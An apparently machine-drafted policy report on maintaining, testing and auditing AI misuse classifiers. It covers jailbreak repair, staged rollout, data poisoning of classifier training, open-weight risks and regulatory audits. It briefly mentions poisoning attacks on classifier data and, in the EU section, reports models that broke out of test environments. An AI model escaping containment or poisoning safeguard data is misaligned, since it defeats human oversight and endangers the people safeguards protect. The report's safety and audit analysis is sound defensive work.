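Some updates make a classifier less strict. One such update, to Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, took Anthropic several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Staff then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still blocked harmful and dual-use research.

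Loosening a classifier can take longer than repairing one because the result is harder to check. Engineers can check a repair by trying the known attack again, but after loosening a classifier they need to know whether any dangerous request now gets through, including kinds nobody has thought to test.

Anthropic's figure of about 85% fewer biology fallbacks measures how much less often users see the safeguards, counting requests in the safety margin as well as mistakes. It doesn't measure how many more harmful requests get through. tbreak's account of Anthropic's September release describes the 85% more narrowly, as the reduction on benign elementary biology and medical questions. Even with that reduction, a professional biologist could see almost as many fallbacks as before.

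The September release also changed the cyber safeguards. Fable 5.1 could look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers had often blocked. According to iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool.

At the same time, Anthropic widened the safety margin because the new model was more capable. The two changes are compatible because Anthropic had begun allowing a common activity while blocking more of the doubtful requests near the activities it still restricted. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. The choice of baseline may also have helped, because the classifier Anthropic added after the June recall had increased false alarms during coding.

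Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that pairing a stronger model with changes that address customers' complaints could become the new standard approach to releases. Responding to complaints creates some pressure to loosen safeguards, because customers notice when a classifier blocks a harmless request but rarely notice when it misses an attack.

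### Testing, staged release and rollback

Before releasing an update, engineers can run regression tests, which check that the new version hasn't lost something the old one could do. These tests need old attacks that the classifier should still block and harmless requests that it should still allow. Sangfor's limit of a five-point drop on earlier threats is a regression test, but it compares each version only with the one before. The score on an old threat could therefore fall by four points in each of five updates, or 20 points in total, without failing the test. Sangfor's scores did not drift this way, and the score for territorial misinformation was 99.1 four updates after the classifier learned it.

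Small regression tests can miss a large change in false positives. A classifier that blocks 0.05% of harmless requests will block an average of one in a test of 2,000. If an update doubles that rate, the average rises to two, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a single test.

Engineers can get more data from a staged release, which applies the update to a small part of the traffic first. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, all but 100 of them harmless, and a faulty update raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. If the provider tries the update on 1% of traffic for a day, the safeguard will block about 500 harmless requests in that traffic instead of the usual 50, and engineers can notice the increase and stop the release. A full release would have blocked about 50,000 harmless requests in the same day.

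The same trial would include only about one harmful request, so the provider would learn almost nothing about missed attacks. It would also leave the old version on 99% of traffic for another day. If the update blocks a jailbreak that attackers are already using, the provider may reasonably accept more false positives and release it to everyone sooner.

If an update causes problems, engineers can restore the previous version. This is safest when the update loosened a safeguard, because the previous version is stricter. If the update blocked a jailbreak, removing it makes the jailbreak work again. Engineers then have to keep the update and accept its false positives, remove it and leave the attack working, or block the attack by cruder means until they have a better version.

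Sangfor starts each version from the same base model, which makes rollback cleaner because nothing from a discarded model carries over. But the system reuses its accumulated training data. If an attacker has planted misleading examples in that data, as in Huang and colleagues' *Rapid Poison*, those examples will affect every later version until somebody removes them.

Sangfor's minimum of 30 similar conversations prevents one strange message from starting an update, but an attacker can send 30 similar messages. Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each threat, partly to make planting data harder. The harmless half of the training data should also help, because if an attacker adds an innocent phrase to fake jailbreaks, harmless examples with the same phrase can teach the classifier not to block it. Neither human review nor the harmless data is certain to protect against planted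 examples that look like a genuine attack.

### Attacks beyond the reach of an update

Attackers were also working faster by the autumn. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers were using agent software originally designed for red-teaming, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, learned from its failures and was cheap to run.

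The NCSC said the weaknesses under attack were not new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools were easy to detect, although later ones might be stealthier. But organisations had less time to correct a mistake. An exposed key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes.

The attackers ran this software on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. A provider's classifier updates still affect resold access, because the requests pass through its servers, but they don't affect models that attackers have downloaded. The Decoder, in discussing open models' cyber abilities, quotes a warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer can publish a safer version later, but it can't make people delete the old one.

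An open-weight developer therefore has to make its most important changes before publication. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in late October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, it did so by removing hacking data from the model's training. This lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

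The model failed twice as often as before, but it still passed four-fifths of the test. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored only 33%, so the reduction removed only a small part of the gain between the two models. People can also train a downloaded model on cyberattack material, though this takes more work than using one that already has the skill.

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available on its own servers about 11 days before 4 November, its promised deadline for publishing the weights. It had planned a similar interval for Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July with the weights to follow by 27 July. The British and American government testing bodies jointly evaluated Kimi K3's cyber abilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Such an interval gives a developer a last chance to act on what outsiders find, but 11 days is short if the fix involves retraining a model of this size.

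A company that keeps its weights private can delay release instead. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

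The release pause is separate from Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, although Johnson's article conflates the two. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the training to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the delay. Ending the release pause depends on the classifiers improving, which could take more or less than six weeks.

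In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier instead of waiting weeks or months for a better one. With the November pause, it accepted such a delay for its next models. Fast updates can correct mistakes after release, but Anthropic evidently did not think they could make up for classifiers that were too weak at the start. The pause applies only to new models, so Anthropic still has to repair the safeguards on those already in use.

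## Late 2026: outside audit of a stack that keeps changing

Anthropic itself judged in November that its misuse classifiers were too weak for its next models, and it will also judge when they are ready. Outsiders would have more reason to accept such judgements if someone independent had checked them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Such an audit can include red-teaming, but it also covers records, server settings and management decisions, which a red team working through the API never sees.

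### What an auditor could check

An auditor of a deployment stack would want to know whether the controls exist, whether they ran, whether they withstand attack, and whether the company reported and fixed its failures.

| Question | Evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the control exist? | Design documents, live server settings, staff interviews | A product or cloud platform that the control doesn't cover |
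| Did it run? | A classifier decision for every request, records of human review | Events that nobody logged |
| Does it work against attack? | Red-teaming of the live stack by people who adapt to it | Attacks the testers didn't think of |
| Did the company report and repair failures? | Dated reports, notices to authorities, new tests after each fix | Failures that nobody noticed |

A control can exist without covering every route to the model. The UK AI Security Institute found configuration errors of this kind in OpenAI's 2025 stack. An auditor therefore has to compare the design documents with the settings on the live servers for each product.

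An auditor could check whether a classifier ran by inspecting a random sample of requests. If a fault lets 1% of requests skip the classifier, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the fault affects one request in 100,000, the auditor needs a sample of about 300,000 for the same chance. Software that matches every request the model answered to a classifier decision, and lists any without one, is more practical. It needs only identifiers and times, so nobody has to read customers' conversations. However, the company supplies both sets of records, and even a tamper-evident log won't show an event that was never recorded.

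Testing whether the controls work takes more skill. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors check whether a failure comes from the interaction between parts of a system, and state which interactions they left untested. When testers report finding no universal jailbreak, readers need to know which interactions they didn't test, how many hours they spent, and what access they had.

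To audit repairs, the auditor needs to know when each report arrived, when staff confirmed it, when the fix went live, and whether the attack still worked afterwards. The auditor could also report a new jailbreak through the public channel, without warning the company, and time the response.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, tightened its cyber safeguards within three weeks, and loosened its biology safeguards in August. A one-year certificate based on release-day tests would have been out of date on both by the end of August.

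If a company updates a classifier every week, an annual test covers one version out of 52. The stack may also change before the auditor finishes. If material changes occur at random, averaging one a week, the chance that none occurs during a four-week audit is e^(−4), or about 2%. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks".

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how a different kind of audit ages. Facchini had language models from five providers act as venture investors and tested whether a founder's name and university affected their decisions. The test ran at three points over 13 months and made 248,400 API calls in total. A year after the September 2025 test, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from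 elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

Facchini lists new safety filters among the changes that providers can make without changing a model's name. The notice that providers promised for changes ranged from none to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less than they had promised.

Jailbreak test results probably go out of date faster than these results did. Every model in the study favoured graduates of elite universities, so an old audit still described the general problem. A new classifier can remove one weakness and introduce another, and attackers will look for whichever remains. They can also make an audit obsolete by inventing a new technique, even if the stack hasn't changed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the discovery of new ways around safeguards is one factor in when it tests.

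Some findings last longer because a company's reporting lines and its rules for approving releases may stay the same through dozens of classifier updates. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth reviews of what changes slowly, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. An auditor can also examine the process that produces each classifier, for instance by checking that engineers ran regression tests before every release. That finding remains valid after the next update, but it doesn't show that the latest version works.

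### Keeping the evidence current

An auditor can't tell which results still apply unless the company records what was running during each test. Facchini wants every API response to identify the model version that produced it. For a deployment stack, the record would also need the classifier versions, their thresholds and the user's access tier. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends timestamping each piece of evidence and linking it automatically to earlier versions. Announcing every classifier change would tell attackers when to try again, but a provider could avoid this by attaching a code to each response that only the auditor can look up.

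The auditor then needs a rule for repeating tests. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of dependencies. Someone reviews the evidence on that date, or earlier if a dependency changes. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* lists events that should prompt a new assessment, including retraining, a change to safeguards and a newly reported attack method.

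Somebody still has to decide which changes are material. Requiring a month of expert attacks after every small adjustment would delay urgent repairs, but a company that decides alone can call a change minor to avoid testing it. One compromise would be to run a fixed set of automated attacks after every update and reserve expert red-teaming for larger updates and some small ones that the auditor picks at random.

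Published repair times would let outsiders compare companies, but only if every company measures from the same event. In the earlier example of slow and fast discovery, one jailbreak worked for 552 hours and the other for 84, but a company that counts from discovery would report 72 hours for both. Averages can also hide the worst cases. If a company fixes nine jailbreaks in two days each and a tenth in 60 days, its median is two days. Companies should therefore also report their longest repair time and any jailbreaks that still work.

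Testers also need continuing access. In June, Anthropic promised the US government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also said it would share the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks for others to test. Government researchers had just tested Fable 5's safeguards in this way. This is one company's promise to one government, and the UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

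The type of access affects what testers can learn. The institute's 2025 testers could not test OpenAI's account bans because the bans were switched off for them. An auditor needs some accounts that the company can ban and some that it can't.

### Two proposals for judging safeguards

The UK institute published a general method in early 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps for a developer:

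1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and any assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards, including those that limit what users can obtain, those that keep attackers out, and those that maintain the other protections over time.
3. Document evidence that they are sufficient, such as red-teaming and automated attacks, and have third parties gather or assess some of it.
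4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify deployment, and share the reasoning with relevant third parties.

A developer could follow all five steps and still set a requirement that is too weak. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* tries to tie the last step to a numerical limit through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Red-teamers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The developer then estimates overall risk from that figure, tests of the model's dangerous capabilities, and assumptions about who might misuse the model. After release, the developer updates the estimate with continuing evidence, such as results from a jailbreak bounty. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer strengthens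 the safeguards or changes the deployment.

Testing a whole stack at once is often impractical, so the example safety case combines separate tests of the stack's components. The result can understate the risk if several components miss the same attacks.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed a standard for biology alone in June 2026. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

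1. Report results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and for false positives.
2. Report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Assess each major deployment separately, since one model may have different safeguards for different users and platforms.
4. Specify how requirements become stricter as a model gives more biological help, even within one capability tier.
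5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other oversight wherever that access relaxes the model's restrictions.

AISI's and GovAI's proposals both call for evidence of how well safeguards withstand attack and for reassessment after release. GovAI puts more weight on comparing companies. Under AISI's five steps, each developer can choose its own tests, so a customer might not be able to compare two good results. GovAI also counts harmless requests that are blocked, which FAR.AI's leaderboard leaves out. GovAI's third recommendation would prevent a company from using tests of Fable as evidence about Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

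Developers would still make the most important decisions under either proposal. AISI lets them write the requirement and decide whether they have met it, though it wants outsiders to review their reasoning. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly test the model's own safeguards and omit access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines questions about the whole stack and sketches combined "safeguard levels", but calls the framework preliminary. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard has a pass mark, and Timm and colleagues report that several frontier models miss it, but the standard covers only a set of readily available jailbreaks.

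### Binding law and voluntary promises

Governments have started to demand some of this evidence, though most of the detailed commitments are still voluntary.

| Measure | What it requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce risks | Binding, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |
| Safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice | Signatories follow more detailed steps for managing those risks | Voluntary, as one way of complying with the Act |
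| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it | Binding |
| White House Accord | Six companies set up internal controls and hire outside auditors | Voluntary |

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't say how many attacks a classifier may miss or how often a company must retest it. The code of practice adds some detail by having signatories define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

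In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after models from both companies had broken out of test environments that summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. The office's requests to providers cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. An auditor hired by a company has no comparable power to demand information the company would rather withhold.

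Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers models that escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Even a successful case might therefore establish little about how well a company must defend a released model against jailbreaks.

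SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. As enacted in 2025, it also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require an outside audit. A company that promises in its framework to retest its safeguards after every major update must legally do so, but a company that promises little can comply easily. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria because new laws increasingly rely on these documents to hold companies to account.

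The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the US administration's term for AI) is more specific about auditors. Under it, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia each agreed on 29 September to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee that oversees the work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

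In early December, the companies agreed dates for these promises. By 31 December, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before the deadline for the minimum standards.

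The Accord covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. But the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the controls mainly as a way to stop models from accessing systems unexpectedly. An auditor who kept to that description could leave out jailbreaks by users.

### Payment, secrecy and a shortage of testers

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for an auditor known for easy reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, and urge research into payment methods that would make auditors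 less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could benefit from more auditing, though these rules would also constrain such organisations.

Outside testers can protect some of their independence by contract. SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI, publishes independent reports where disclosure is appropriate. It bars companies from training on its questions, doesn't share the solutions to its private tests, and reports only overall scores so that a developer can't tune a model to particular questions. These rules keep the tests useful for the next model, but they make the current one harder to fix because the developer doesn't learn which dangerous questions got past the safeguards.

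Companies have good reasons to keep effective jailbreaks and harmful answers secret, but that secrecy can also hide poor tests and slow repairs. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI found that developers' biological evaluations are often opaque, and judged that fear of spreading dangerous information is unlikely to be the full reason. Publishing the tests also has a drawback, because models quickly reach top scores on publicly described benchmarks, which are then of little use for measuring further progress.

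Companies could publish much of what outsiders need without giving attackers much help, including the severity and repair-time figures that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. The auditor should have a say in what the public version omits, because a company that edits it alone can remove embarrassing failures along with dangerous details.

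Frequent retesting also requires people who are hard to find. Suppose six companies each run three versions of their stack and make one material change to each version every month, and each retest takes two experts two weeks. The retests would take 864 weeks of expert work a year, or about 19 full-time experts. Weekly changes would require more than 80. Few people can both find a universal jailbreak and judge whether an answer about a pathogen would work. Automated tests could do some of the routine work. Requiring people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors would make the shortage worse, because many of the people with the right experience work at AI companies.

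Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance an audit could provide. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more access to internal information and a view of the whole company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company. The auditors companies hire by 31 December will therefore have to trust some of what they are told.
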